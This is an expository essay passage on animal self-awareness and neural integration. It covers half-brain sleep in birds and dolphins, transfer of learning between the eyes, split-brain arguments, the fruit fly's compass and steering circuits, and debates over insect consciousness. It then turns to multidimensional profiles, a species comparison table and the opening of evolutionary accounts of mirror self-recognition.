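Niels Rattenborg's team recorded the brain activity of mallards sleeping in rows of four. A predator is more likely to reach the ducks at the ends first, since they have a neighbour on only one side. Milius (1999), in *Half-asleep birds choose which half dozes*, reports that 16 birds took turns in the different positions. When at an end, they spent about 32 percent of their sleeping time half asleep, compared with about 12 percent in the middle. Ducks at the ends tended to keep the outward eye open. Rattenborg, Lima and Amlaner (1999), in *Facultative control of avian unihemispheric sleep under the risk of predation*, report that they also reacted quickly to threatening images shown to the open eye.

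The duck seems to use information about its own place in the group to decide which half of its brain may sleep, but each hemisphere could instead follow a simple rule of its own, such as staying awake when its eye sees no neighbour. Rattenborg once saw a pet cockatiel perched beside a mirror close the eye facing the mirror. This fits the simple rule well, because a reflection offers no protection.

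Frigatebirds spend weeks over the ocean without landing on the water. *Evidence that birds sleep in mid-flight* (Rattenborg, Voirin and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from 14 frigatebirds on flights of up to ten days. In flight, the birds slept only about 41 minutes a day, in bouts that averaged 11 seconds. About 72 percent of their slow-wave sleep in flight was deeper in one hemisphere than in the other, compared with 48 percent on land. When they slept this way while circling, the eye connected to the more wakeful hemisphere mostly faced into the turn. The researchers infer that the birds kept this eye open to watch for other birds, though they could not see whether it was open.

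At other times both hemispheres slept at once and the birds kept soaring, so staying in the air evidently does not require a waking hemisphere. Steady flight or swimming during half-brain sleep is therefore poor evidence that the waking half contains everything the animal knows about its body.

### Dolphins on watch for days

A harder task gives a better idea of what a half-asleep animal can do. In *Dolphin continuous auditory vigilance for five days*, Ridgway, Carder and Finneran (2006) played two dolphins a half-second tone every 30 seconds, day and night, for five days. Every 4 to 24 minutes a longer tone replaced it, and the dolphin had about 20 seconds to press a paddle in response. Over five such sessions, the dolphins detected between 87 and 99 percent of the longer tones. They responded more slowly at night, but no more slowly on the fifth day than on the first. In the worst session,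 a male named WEN did not respond to any tone for four hours on the last night and appeared to be asleep.

A 2009 follow-up added a visual task at night, in which the dolphins had to whistle at one pattern of lights and make a burst of clicks at another. Yong (2009), in *Dolphins stay alert after five straight days of round-the-clock vigilance*, reports no decline over the five days, but Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues (2012), in *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption*, describe the same visual results as slightly worse by the end. In their own experiment, dolphins used echolocation to search eight points around a pen for simulated echoes. A female named SAY detected 96 to 99.6 percent of them in three five-day sessions, and a male named NAY detected 75 to 86 percent. SAY then worked for 15 days without a significant decline, until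 a winter storm ended the test.

The usual explanation is that the hemispheres take turns. If so, whichever half is awake must have access to the rule about the paddle. But nobody recorded brain activity during these tests, and Branstetter and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive physiological evidence is missing. WEN's four hours without a response are also a reason for caution, since a dolphin with half its brain awake should have been able to answer at least some of the tones, unless it no longer wanted the fish reward.

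Even with recordings, pressing a paddle requires very little self-knowledge. Researchers could instead use the gesture that tells a dolphin to repeat its last action. While one hemisphere slept, they would ask for an action gentle enough not to wake it, perhaps a flick of the tail. They would give the repeat gesture after the hemispheres had switched roles. A dolphin that repeated the action would have a memory of its own behavior that outlasted the switch.

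### What passes from one eye to the other

Experimenters can study waking birds more directly by training one eye at a time. Nearly all the fibres from a bird's eye cross to the opposite side of the brain, so covering one eye sends most of what the bird sees to one hemisphere, although some still reaches the other, according to *Brain Lateralization and Cognitive Capacity*. Birds have no *corpus callosum*, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres in humans and most other mammals, and only a few thinner bundles connect the two sides. *Multi-channel recordings reveal age-related differences in the sleep* found that activity in zebra finches was about half as strongly linked between hemispheres as within them.

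Whether learning transfers between the eyes depends on what the bird has learned. Catania (1965), in *INTEROCULAR TRANSFER OF DISCRIMINATIONS IN THE PIGEON*, trained pigeons with one eye covered to tell apart colours, brightnesses or shapes, and they could still do so with the eye that had been covered. Learning transferred even for colours shown to one side of the head, where later experiments mostly found no transfer. Differences in the amount of training might explain the conflict.

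Stevens and Kirsch (1980), in *Interocular transfer in pigeons of color discrimination but not motor response training*, found that pigeons trained to peck a key for grain with one eye open did not peck it at all when only the other eye could see. After they had learned to peck with the second eye as well, their colour training carried over from one eye to the other. The birds apparently shared "this colour means food" between the hemispheres more easily than "pecking here brings food". The second is closer to self-knowledge because it concerns the bird's own action. But the pigeons might also have held back because the box looked unfamiliar through the new eye.

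In ducklings, an important memory also did not transfer from one eye to the other. The ducklings imprinted on a red or blue decoy with one eye covered, then chose between the two colours within the next three hours. Neuroscience News' *Ducklings Maintain Two Separate Memory Banks of Visual Information* reports that they followed the decoy they had imprinted on when using both eyes or the trained eye, but had no reliable preference when using only the other eye. The memory may have needed more time to transfer.

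Dolphins have a small corpus callosum, and their optic nerves cross completely. *Dolphins maintain round-the-clock visual vigilance* (2009) reports that after Ridgway's team taught the dolphin SAY the light patterns through her right eye, she recognised them with her left eye without further training. This is a clear case of transfer between the hemispheres, though in only one animal.

### When each half has learned a different rule

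Training the two hemispheres to make conflicting choices can show whether they reach decisions separately. Adam and Güntürkün (2009), in *When One Hemisphere Takes Control*, taught 14 pigeons a different pair of colours through each eye. A bird might learn with its right eye that red brings food and green does not, and with its left eye that cyan brings food and magenta does not. With both eyes open, it then saw red combined with magenta, or green combined with cyan. Pecking at red and magenta meant following what the right eye, and so the left hemisphere, had learned. Four pigeons mostly followed the right hemisphere and two the left, while the other eight showed no clear dominance.

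Manns, Haselhuhn and Freund (2025), in *Dynamics and development of interhemispheric conflict solving in pigeons*, gave 20 pigeons a similar test with far more trials. One hemisphere dominated in 13 of them, the left in nine and the right in four. Only six birds had shown any dominance in the first session, so for most it developed with experience.

The researchers then covered one eye. A pigeon that favoured one hemisphere's rule with both eyes open tended to favour the same rule with either eye covered (*r* = 0.68 with only the right eye open and 0.83 with only the left). The researchers had expected it to follow the rule it had learned with the open eye, since the hemisphere opposite that eye had the more direct view of the colours. A hemisphere with little direct view of the colours could therefore still determine the choice. This is the best evidence here against two separate decision-makers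 in a pigeon's brain.

The pigeons also responded more slowly in conflicts than in easy choices, which suggests that one hemisphere was influencing the other. If the faster hemisphere's command had simply reached the muscles first, conflicts should have taken no longer. However, the pigeons may have hesitated because the conflicting combinations never earned food.

*Pigeons show how meta-control enables decision-making in an ambiguous world* found similar dominance when the pigeons had learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs, so the effect is not limited to colours. But in all these experiments, one rule mostly overrides the other. A trade-off like the one rats made between cold and sweetness would be better evidence of common control. Researchers could test for this in pigeons by making one eye's colour worth more food and checking whether the birds' choices shift gradually towards it.

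### Split-brain patients and the problem of counting subjects

People became interested in divided hemispheres because of *split-brain* patients, whose corpus callosum was surgically cut, usually to treat severe epilepsy. When shown different things on the left and right, such a patient can say what was on the right and draw what was on the left, but not the reverse. In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) note that Birch and colleagues call birds "natural split-brains" and wonder whether every bird might be a pair of cooperating conscious subjects.

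The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter has argued most fully that split-brain patients contain two subjects. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People who have lost one hemisphere are still conscious, so one hemisphere and the rest of the body are enough for consciousness.
2. A split-brain patient has two hemispheres that could each do this with the same body.
3. The patient cannot report or use what the two hemispheres see together, so these experiences are not parts of one larger experience.
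4. All of a subject's experiences at one time are parts of one larger experience, so there must be two subjects.

If a half-asleep dolphin is conscious at all, it is a natural, temporary version of the patient in step 1, but this does not support the rest of the argument. Schechter concedes that two hemispheres might form only one subject when both are working, even if each could support a subject alone. Gottlieb also rejects step 3, because a person might experience two things together without being able to report them together. He puts the probability that a split-brain patient contains two subjects at 10 percent at most, and makes the same case against counting two subjects in a chicken.

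A more practical weakness in inferring separate selves from separate processing is that the hemispheres can still affect each other. Surgery on the corpus callosum leaves the brainstem intact, and emotional tone can still pass between a patient's hemispheres. Both halves also share one body and one set of surroundings, so if one half turns the head, the view that reaches the other changes too. Through this shared body and environment, a bird's hemispheres could hold consistent information about its size, hunger or injuries without exchanging much directly. Well-coordinated behaviour therefore does not prove that they share a self-model.

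### One self, two, or degrees of unity

Perhaps a bird or dolphin has one self-model and varying resources for running it. If so, what it learns about itself through one hemisphere should soon be available to the other. The results from SAY's untrained eye and the pigeons with one eye covered fit this, but they involved colours and light patterns rather than anything about the animals themselves. A better test would be to put a lightweight frame on a crow's back, cover one eye, and let the bird learn which gaps are now too narrow. If it also hesitated at those gaps the first time it saw them with only the other eye, that would show that its hemispheres share information about its body. The crow would have to learn by sight as far as possible, because bumping the frame could inform both hemispheres at once.

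Two cooperating selves would be more plausible if the hemispheres could persistently disagree about the animal itself. For example, a crow might keep treating the same gap as wide enough for its body when using its left eye and too narrow when using its right. Different behaviour with each eye is not enough, because a single self could also produce it by treating a covered eye as a cue, as Catania's pigeons could have done when they learned rules that depended on which eye was covered.

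The evidence so far best fits the view that unity comes in degrees. Pigeons' hemispheres shared information about colours but not the habit of pecking, ducklings' hemispheres did not share information about a new decoy within three hours, and the dominance of one hemisphere grew with practice. If self-related information follows the same pattern, some of it should cross quickly, some slowly and some hardly at all. A bird's self-model would then be partly unified, like the octopus's, but nobody has measured this yet.

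Like all birds, crows and jays lack a corpus callosum, and dolphins have a small one, yet both groups solve new problems flexibly. Intelligence therefore doesn't require a thick connection between the hemispheres, and inspecting oneself in a mirror may not either. The dolphins in Loth's study turned the eye on their marked side towards the mirror. Because visual information from each eye goes first to one hemisphere, a dolphin might find its mark using the visual areas of only half its brain.

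## How insects combine body, heading and need in a small brain

A fruit fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons, and a single octopus arm has about 440 times as many. The *central complex*, a group of structures in the middle of the fly's brain, combines the fly's heading, movements and internal state to steer it. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of these structures, so they can follow information about the animal itself from one set of neurons to the next, which nobody can yet do in a crow or a dolphin.

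### A compass that turns with the fly

In 2015, the neuroscientists Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded the fly's compass at work. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how they held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a floating foam ball, facing a screen whose picture moved as it turned the ball. They monitored neurons in the *ellipsoid body*, a ring that these neurons divide into 16 wedges. At certain headings, about five or six wedges became more active, and this "bump" of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned.

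Sixteen wedges cover a full circle, so each stands for 22.5 degrees. If the fly turns 90 degrees to the right, the bump moves about four wedges the other way, as a compass needle swings left across the dial when a hiker turns right. The bump has no fixed north, so the wedge that stands for a given direction can change from one outing to the next, as long as it stays the same during each.

*Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* reports that the bump persists in darkness, so the bump does not simply copy what the fly sees. The usual explanation is a *ring attractor*, a circuit in which active neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit neurons farther round the ring. The excitation keeps the bump going without sensory input, and the inhibition stops it from spreading.

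In the dark, an animal's internal compass is useful only if it tracks the animal's turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* shows that a second set of neurons signals how fast the fly is turning, and that these signals move the bump around the ring. The signals presumably come from cues such as efference copy, which would here do more than cancel a sensation, because the bump keeps its new position after the turn ends.

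### How a remembered direction becomes a turn

To steer, the fly also needs a goal. Neurons in the *fan-shaped body*, the largest part of the central complex, hold a goal direction in the same world-centred terms as the compass. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, describe a circuit that compares the two and produces a body-centred instruction to turn left or right. A simplified version works like this:

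1. The compass supplies the fly's heading, *h*, and the goal neurons supply the goal direction, *g*. Both are angles measured clockwise from the same reference direction.
2. Steering neurons on the two sides of the brain receive the heading rotated by 90 degrees, in opposite directions.
3. Each side compares its rotated heading with the goal and becomes more active the better they match.
4. The fly turns towards the side with the stronger signal.

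If the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they match, the right-turn signal is cos(*g* − *h* − 90°) and the left-turn signal is cos(*g* − *h* + 90°). Subtracting the second from the first gives 2 sin(*g* − *h*), which is positive when the goal is to the right, negative when it is to the left, and zero when the fly faces it. The difference is also zero when the goal is directly behind, but any small drift then produces a turn towards the goal.

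The rotation is visible in the wiring. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a 2021 map of this region's neurons and their connections, shows that the steering neurons connect parts of the compass and the fan-shaped body that are about 90 degrees apart.

But the wiring need not be so regular. In *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, Mitchell and Webb (2026) derive five rules that such a circuit must follow. One is that the preferred directions of the compass neurons must surround the animal, with less than 180 degrees between neighbours. At least three neurons are necessary, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. They then simulated a deliberately uneven circuit, with four compass neurons that preferred 350, 10, 90 and 200 degrees, and it steered successfully. Different insects, and perhaps more distantly related animals, could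 therefore steer in the same way with different wiring.

### A worked example of finding the way home

Ants and bees can wander far from the nest and return efficiently across nearly featureless ground. They do this by *path integration*, adding up their own movements to work out where they are. *Spatiotemporal computations in the insect celestial compass* (2025) presents a model in which the central complex multiplies heading by speed and uses the result to update a running memory.

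Suppose an ant walks at 10 centimetres a second, first north for 30 seconds and then east for 40.

| Part of the walk | Heading | Distance | Added to "north" | Added to "east" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 3 m | 3 m | 0 m |
| Second | 90° | 4 m | 0 m | 4 m |
| Total | – | 7 m | 3 m | 4 m |

To get home, the ant has to travel 3 metres south and 4 metres west. The straight line is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres long and points 233 degrees clockwise from north. The ant faces east, at 90 degrees, so the nest is 143 degrees to its right. The steering signal is 2 sin(143°), or about 1.2. Because the signal is positive, the ant turns right until it falls to zero. After the ant walks 5 metres, both totals are back to zero.

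The method depends on accurate information about the ant's own movement. If its compass were wrong by 10 degrees only during the second part of the walk, the ant would finish about 70 centimetres from the nest.

The ant's memory can be read as being about itself or about the world, because both descriptions contain the same information. If the ant is three metres north and four metres east of the nest, then the nest is three metres south and four metres west of the ant.

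### Flies that remembered the way back to a smell

Siciliano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, found that fruit flies, which have no nest to return to, use memory as well as reflex to follow smells. Biologists had long thought that the flies relied mostly on reflex, heading upwind when they caught a scent and zigzagging when they lost it. In the experiment, flies walked on a ball in darkness while a nozzle blew air at them from a constant virtual direction. The researchers added the smell of cider vinegar whenever a fly's path took it into an invisible corridor 50 millimetres wide.

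The flies followed one edge of the corridor, spending about five seconds inside at a time and then wandering out, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres. They returned by shorter, straighter paths than they had taken out. Simulated flies that combined the real flies' steps and turns at random needed much longer routes.

In another test, the corridor was removed while a fly was outside it. The fly kept heading in the direction that had previously brought it back to the smell, even far past where the edge had been. When flies were outside the corridor, goal neurons in the fan-shaped body signalled the direction back. The flies seemed to remember a direction but not a distance, which makes sense because a real scent plume moves.

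The central complex can therefore store a goal that the fly has just learned and cannot currently sense. To use that goal, the fly has to keep relating it to its own changing heading.

### Adding hunger and experience

An insect also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators and judge when to go home, all while spending energy on flight. Much of what insects learn about the value of things depends on the *mushroom bodies*, a pair of structures important for learning and memory. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe how hunger changes the output of the mushroom bodies. Flies are attracted to food-related cues, and learn about food, only when they are hungry. What an insect has learned about an object then affects whether the central complex steers the insect towards it or away.

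A hungry fly can therefore smell the same vinegar and walk the same way as a well-fed one, but end up with a different goal. When the fly's brain compares its heading with its goal, it combines information about the fly's orientation, past and current needs.

### Barron and Klein's argument for insect experience

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein used this kind of integration to argue that insects may have subjective experience. The argument has four steps:

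1. In vertebrates, structures in and around the midbrain, an old part of the brain below the cortex, model the moving animal in its surroundings.
2. This integrated model, built from the animal's own perspective, is enough for basic subjective experience.
3. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
4. Insects therefore have a capacity for basic subjective experience.

Barron and Klein think the vertebrate and insect systems both evolved to deal with self-caused sensations and navigation. They trace both systems to the Cambrian, which began about 539 million years ago. By the dates given earlier, the two lineages had separated before then, so the systems would have evolved convergently unless the lineages' common ancestor had a simpler version.

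Steps 1 and 3 are about integration, and steps 2 and 4 are about experience. The discoveries about the fly's compass support step 3 but cannot support step 2. The fly combines its heading, goal and hunger even if step 2 is false. Most of the criticism has been about experience, so much of it does not weaken the case for an insect self-model.

### Objections to the midbrain premise

Barron and Klein took the second step from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who argued that people can be conscious without a cortex. Part of his evidence was that children born without most of their cortex still respond to some of what happens around them. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), Key and colleagues reply that these children often have some cortex left, and that Merker recorded impressions of five of them without brain scans or systematic tests. They add that removing the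 superior colliculus, the visual part of the midbrain, impairs vision only modestly in rodents and primates, whereas damage to the visual cortex can make people blind.

These are good reasons to doubt the premise. Even Mallatt and his co-author Todd Feinberg, who mostly support Barron and Klein, call some of Merker's ideas controversial. Klein and Barron (2016) answer in *Insect consciousness* that the midbrain provides the capacity for experience while the cortex shapes what people experience, so losing sight need not mean losing that capacity. They also point out that an animal that has lost its cortex differs from one that never had one. The functions that support experience may have come to depend on the cortex in mammals but not in other animals. That is possible, but it makes the premise harder to test on mammals.

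Key and colleagues propose that a brain can experience a stimulus only if it is aware of its own processing of that stimulus. They think this awareness requires a model outside the sensory pathway that predicts the pathway's output, a separate region that compares the prediction with the actual output, and a second model that predicts the first model's output using information from the rest of the brain. They traced how signals from harmful stimuli travel through the nervous systems of larval and adult flies and found no such arrangement. They conclude that flies cannot feel pain, but accept that their theory or current knowledge of the wiring may be incomplete.

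This requirement is for a self-model of the brain's own processing rather than of the animal's body or movement. A fly could lack one and still track its heading very well. Klein and Barron were already sceptical of an earlier version of the requirement, which called for networks that observe the brain's own activity. They argue that insects have such networks if the term only means circuits that summarise or feed back sensory information, and that requiring more comes close to placing a second brain inside the first.

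By 2025, Klein and Barron explicitly assumed that certain brain structures are sufficient for consciousness, and then asked what those structures do. The fly's wiring cannot show whether that assumption is true.

### Are the two centres connected well enough?

Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, raises an objection that bears more directly on unity. In people, pain depends on a network that combines sensation, emotion, memory and thought, but in insects, the mushroom bodies and the central complex seem to process harmful stimuli mostly in parallel. A honeybee's mushroom bodies contain up to 170,000 internal neurons but only a few hundred that carry signals out. Adamo also reported no direct connections between the mushroom bodies and the fan-shaped body. She cites a proposal that homing ants switch between using remembered scenery, which depends on the mushroom bodies, and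 using cues from the sky, which depends on the central complex.

Adamo also described indirect links between the two systems, and expected that further research might reveal more integration. Without such links, an insect would have two separate systems taking turns to control one body. The 2021 wiring map did reveal more integration. *Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'*, a commentary on the map, reports that signals about experience and internal state reach the fan-shaped body from many brain areas, including the mushroom bodies. Key and colleagues, who doubt that insects are conscious, also call the fan-shaped body a major target of mushroom-body output.

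Adamo's point about the small number of output neurons still matters, because such a narrow connection could carry "approach this" or "avoid that" but not everything the fly has learned about an object. That would be enough to combine needs with steering, but it would be much less than a shared store of everything the insect has registered about itself.

### Merker's test and the question of viewpoint

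In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker welcomes the extension to insects and argues that the number of neurons should not decide the matter, since even the detailed black-and-white image a person sees with one eye amounts to only about 164,000 pixels. For him, the arrangement matters. In his theory, a decision-making centre sits inside a map of the body, which sits inside a map of the world, and all three share one coordinate system centred on the animal. He asks physiologists to find out whether information in the insect brain comes together in such a system.

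The steering experiments partly answer this question, but not quite in the way Merker's theory requires. The fly's brain compares heading and goal in a shared system, but that system is centred on the world. Only the resulting instruction to turn is centred on the body, and the circuit does not need a map of the fly's legs, wings and head to produce it.

Klein and Barron's newer theory can accommodate this because it no longer requires a simple map of the animal in its world. In their view, an insect represents the world "from here" without representing itself as a self. This account fits the evidence better than the nested maps do. A fly that tracks its heading has a point of view in the modest sense that the directions it can use depend on which way it is facing.

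### What insects do with information about their own bodies

The central complex deals mainly with where an insect is facing and going, but some insects also act on information about their size. Chittka and colleagues describe how bumblebees inspect a gap from different angles before flying through it, with larger bees spending longer on narrow gaps. If the gap is about as wide as her wingspan or narrower, a bee angles her body to avoid hitting the sides. A habit of avoiding small holes would not fully explain this, because she adjusts how she flies as well as whether she goes. Locusts' judgements also vary with their own body size.

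Chittka and colleagues see further signs of body awareness in *Cataglyphis* ants, which free trapped nestmates. Rescuers bite hard at a nylon thread holding the victim but pull only gently on the victim's legs. Several ants may be digging at once, so each has to tell the thread from the victim's legs, the other rescuers' legs and its own. The ants could do much of this by smell or touch, without an internal model of a body.

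Chittka and colleagues also suggest that animals leave their own limbs alone because they register what belongs to them. But Adamo notes that injured cockroaches and Mormon crickets will eat their own internal organs, even when not short of food. An insect can evidently have precise information about its body for one purpose and fail to use similar information for another.

Honeybees may be able to judge what they know. Clint Perry and Barron trained them to choose between visual patterns, rewarding correct choices with sugar and punishing mistakes with bitter quinine. The bees could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the patterns were hard to tell apart, which improved their success rate, and they applied the same tactic to a new task.

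The transfer makes it less likely that the bees had only learned which particular patterns to avoid. But Klein and Barron concede that a bee would not need to represent its own uncertainty, because it could leave by default whenever two options seemed equally attractive. The bees also saw the patterns before leaving, so the experiment lacks the safeguard that made Hampton's macaque study convincing.

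Mirror tests reveal even less about insects. *Polistes* paper wasps recognise nestmates by their faces, which makes them better candidates for the test than most insects. When researchers painted visible marks on wasps' faces, the wasps touched the mirror more than when the paint was transparent, but they did not groom the marks. They had noticed the unusual face but may have taken it for a stranger's. Recognising faces is therefore not enough to pass the test, although cleaner wrasse may rely on it to do so. *Myrmica* ants reportedly passed a mirror test, but the experiment lacked proper controls.

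### A self-model, a map or both

An insect has a self-model by the definition used here, because its compass holds information about its own orientation and the insect uses that information to decide where to go. If it also keeps track of how far it has travelled, it has a simple map, since knowing its position relative to the nest also tells it where the nest is. Neuroscientists have found that the central complex represents heading and goal relative to the world and the turn relative to the body, so "body-centred map" is a misleading name for it.

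The self-model is also partly unified. Movement updates the heading, memory and hunger affect the goal, and a single comparison of heading and goal produces an action. This is better evidence of integration than coordinated movement alone, because researchers have traced the signals to the place where they combine.

Researchers have not found a link between this system and the insect's other self-related abilities. The bumblebee's information about her wingspan might reach the central complex, or it might stay in the circuits that control flight through gaps. A foraging bee's wings wear down as she ages, but nobody has shown that the same information about this wear affects which gaps she enters, how far she flies from the nest and whether she opts out of a difficult choice. Until someone does, the evidence best supports a small, well-integrated self-model for steering, alongside other abilities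 that may not share its information.

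## Do the abilities occur together, and how often did they evolve?

The animals tested so far do not fit on a single scale of self-awareness, with fruit flies near the bottom and chimpanzees near the top. On such a scale, every animal with a higher-ranked ability would also have the lower-ranked ones, and not all of them do.

Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, describe three types of self-awareness, in order of increasing complexity: awareness of one's own body, awareness of others as separate subjects, and awareness of one's own mental states. Rhesus macaques do well on one of the best tests of the third type, declining memory tests when they have forgotten the answer, but they fail the mirror test, which tests for the first. Cleaner wrasses seem to pass the mirror test, but nobody has tested whether they know when they have forgotten something.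 How a species ranks would therefore depend on the test. Browning and Veit accept that an animal can have more of one type and less of another.

### Profiles instead of a ladder

Doctors often rate patients with disorders of consciousness on a scale from coma to full wakefulness. Birch and colleagues warn against extending this scale to animals, partly because critics doubt that it fits even human patients. They instead give each species a profile with five dimensions: perceptual richness (how much detail an animal experiences through each sense), evaluative richness (how finely it weighs good against bad), unity at a given moment, temporality (integration over time, including memory and planning) and selfhood.

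Unity and selfhood have separate tests in this framework. Researchers can test unity by checking whether learning transfers between the eyes, how an animal responds when its eyes receive conflicting information, and whether half its brain can sleep. Tests of selfhood include the mirror test, body-as-obstacle tasks, and whether an animal uses its own past experience to predict what another will do. Birch and colleagues guess from anatomy that experience is more unified in mammals than in birds, and more unified in birds than in octopuses and their relatives. Even if they are right, a crow could know more about itself than a rat does. An animal could also score high on both unity and selfhood without having a unified self-model, because the information it combines might not be about itself.

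*Profiles of animal consciousness* (Dung and Newen, 2023) expands the list to ten dimensions. Four concern experience of the world, three concern the self (self-related unity, agency and body ownership), and three concern ways of processing information, such as reasoning. Each gets a score from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Primates score 3 on almost everything, partly because they can transfer learning between the eyes. They score 2 for body ownership because there is only weak evidence that they experience anything like the rubber-hand illusion. Every species scores 0 for the intensity of its feelings because nobody knows how to compare intensity between species.

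Rodents score lower than primates on several dimensions and higher on none. Dung and Newen say that primates therefore have a "higher level" of consciousness in a meaningful sense. Two groups can be placed on a ladder like this only when the evidence shows that one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

Dung and Newen measure an animal's self-related unity at a given moment by the mirror test and signs of bodily awareness. An animal could do well on both using two unconnected stores of information, so success on both doesn't show that it has a unified self-model, even though self-related unity sounds like what such a model requires.

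*A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) starts from the self rather than from consciousness. It applies to animals the *pattern theory of self*, which the philosopher Shaun Gallagher developed for humans. The theory treats a self as a pattern of related elements. The paper lists nine, including bodily processes, emotion, social relations, memory, tools and social norms. No element is necessary or ranks above the others, and each comes in degrees. For example, an octopus might have very little of the social element but a lot of the tool element.

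This allows for selves very unlike ours, but it also makes it hard to find an animal without one. The paper's examples include hermit crabs that rely on shells and meerkats that help to raise one another's young. A crab could use information about its own size to choose a shell, but it could also try shells until one feels right, which wouldn't require it to know its size. The theory rightly places unity in the relations between elements, but the paper leaves most of the measurement of these elements to future research.

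### Arbitrary dimensions and uncertain scores

The number of dimensions is partly a matter of taste. Birch and colleagues have five and admit that they had to be pragmatic. Dung and Newen have ten, but they score each of the two kinds of unity both at a given moment and over time, which produces 12 scores. The choice of number does little harm if the dimensions only help researchers decide what to study. It matters more when researchers compare whole profiles, because an animal would get credit twice for an ability that two dimensions both measure.

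There is also no agreed way to turn results into scores. Dung and Newen say that no algorithm can fully do this, and they leave the judgement to experts. They give a score of 0 when there is no evidence either way, so their scores are minimums. Rodents, for example, got 0 for self-related unity at a given moment, because Dung and Newen knew of no relevant evidence of bodily awareness and no rodent had passed the mirror test. A year later, researchers reported that rats take their own size into account. On a chart, this 0, which reflected a lack of research, looks the same as a 0 for repeated failure.

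Dung and Newen acknowledge another problem with combining species. Suppose a high score requires two abilities, and one species in a group has only the first while another has only the second. The group seems to deserve the high score, although no animal in it does. Their score for primates may have this problem. They give primates a 3 for self-related unity at a given moment because some species pass the mirror test and because of other evidence, including recordings from monkeys' neurons, but monkeys do not pass the ordinary mirror test.

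### Which species have which abilities?

The table below gives each species its own row to avoid this problem. "Supported" means that reasonably well-controlled experiments make the ability likely. "Disputed" means that the results are mixed, come from a single animal or face a serious unanswered objection. "Failed" means that the animals did not pass without special training. "Untested" means that none of the experiments discussed so far tested the ability in that species, though less well-known studies may have.

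The agency column covers picking out or repeating one's own actions. Efference copies alone do not count, because nearly every animal that moves probably has something like them. The last column covers any transfer or combination of information between parts of the nervous system, even if the information isn't about the animal itself.

| Species | Mirror recognition | Agency | Body knowledge | Memory and confidence | Neural integration |
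|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | supported | supported | disputed | disputed | supported |
| Rhesus macaque | failed | supported | untested | supported | supported |
| Dog | failed | supported | supported | disputed | untested |
| Asian elephant | disputed | untested | disputed | untested | untested |
| Bottlenose dolphin | supported | supported | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Eurasian magpie | disputed | untested | untested | untested | untested |
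| California scrub jay | untested | untested | untested | supported | untested |
| Goffin's cockatoo | failed | untested | supported | untested | untested |
| Pigeon | failed | untested | untested | untested | disputed |
| Cleaner wrasse | disputed | untested | disputed | disputed | untested |
| Common octopus | failed | untested | disputed | untested | supported |
| Bumblebee | untested | untested | supported | untested | untested |
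| Honeybee | untested | untested | untested | disputed | untested |
| Fruit fly | untested | untested | untested | untested | supported |

Of the 70 cells, 35 are empty, 15 are supported, 15 are disputed and five are failures. No species has support in all five columns, and only the rows for chimpanzees and dolphins are complete. Researchers have tested these two animals thoroughly partly because they already thought they were intelligent. Self-related abilities may therefore seem to cluster in intelligent animals because those are the animals researchers have tested most.

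Combining the three insects into one row would leave two empty cells instead of 12. That row would look like good evidence of a rich self-model, but the knowledge of wingspan would come from bumblebees, the caution from honeybees and the compass from fruit flies.

The clearest pattern is that animals can have other self-related abilities without passing the mirror test. Macaques can pick out the cursor they control, and dogs know when they are holding down a mat. *Body awareness in Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)* (Hundegger, Folkertsma and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest example, in a species of parrot. The researchers asked 15 birds to hand over a ball while standing on a mat. The birds stepped off in 98 percent of trials when the ball was tied to the mat, 39 percent when it was fixed to the ground, and less than 1 percent when it was loose. The difference was clear from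 the first session. As with the dogs, the birds may have responded to how the mat moved when they pulled, and Hundegger and colleagues acknowledge that their preliminary test did not exactly reproduce the forces involved.

They conclude that self-representation is a group of related abilities that can vary separately. The results fit this view, but also fit a single self-model that is harder to apply to a mirror. A single self-model would be harder to reconcile with a species that clearly passed the mirror test but could not tell when its own body was in the way, but the table contains no such species.

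All five failures are in the mirror column, partly because the mirror test has a clear pass mark and a long history of published failures. In the other columns, most entries with negative results also have positive ones and so count as disputed, as with chimpanzees' memory and confidence.

A column may also group different abilities. To pass the mirror test, a chimpanzee touches its brow, a dolphin turns one eye towards the glass and a wrasse scrapes its throat. Browning and Veit describe a smell-based version for snakes, which one species of garter snake passed and ball pythons did not. They doubt that anyone knows how to interpret such tests.

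*The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* offers a more precise way to compare animals. Researchers would first specify which sense the animal uses, the relevant property of its body or actions, and the kind of problem it is solving. They would then change the situation and check whether its behaviour still depends on that property. In this scheme, a bee at a gap and a dog at a hole in a fence both have to judge whether their bodies will fit, even if they use different senses. Comparing them on this problem is fairer than asking whether both are self-aware, but it doesn't show whether either animal uses the information for anything else.

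### Four evolutionary histories

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of how self-awareness evolved, based almost entirely on mirror tests.

The simplest explanation is a single origin in the ancestors of great apes, which critics call the "Big Bang" theory. Anderson and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, argue that self-recognition sets humans and great apes apart from other primates. On this account, the positive results from dolphins, elephants, magpies and wrasses are mistaken or inconclusive. This explanation requires very little evolutionary change, but it means dismissing the better dolphin experiments.

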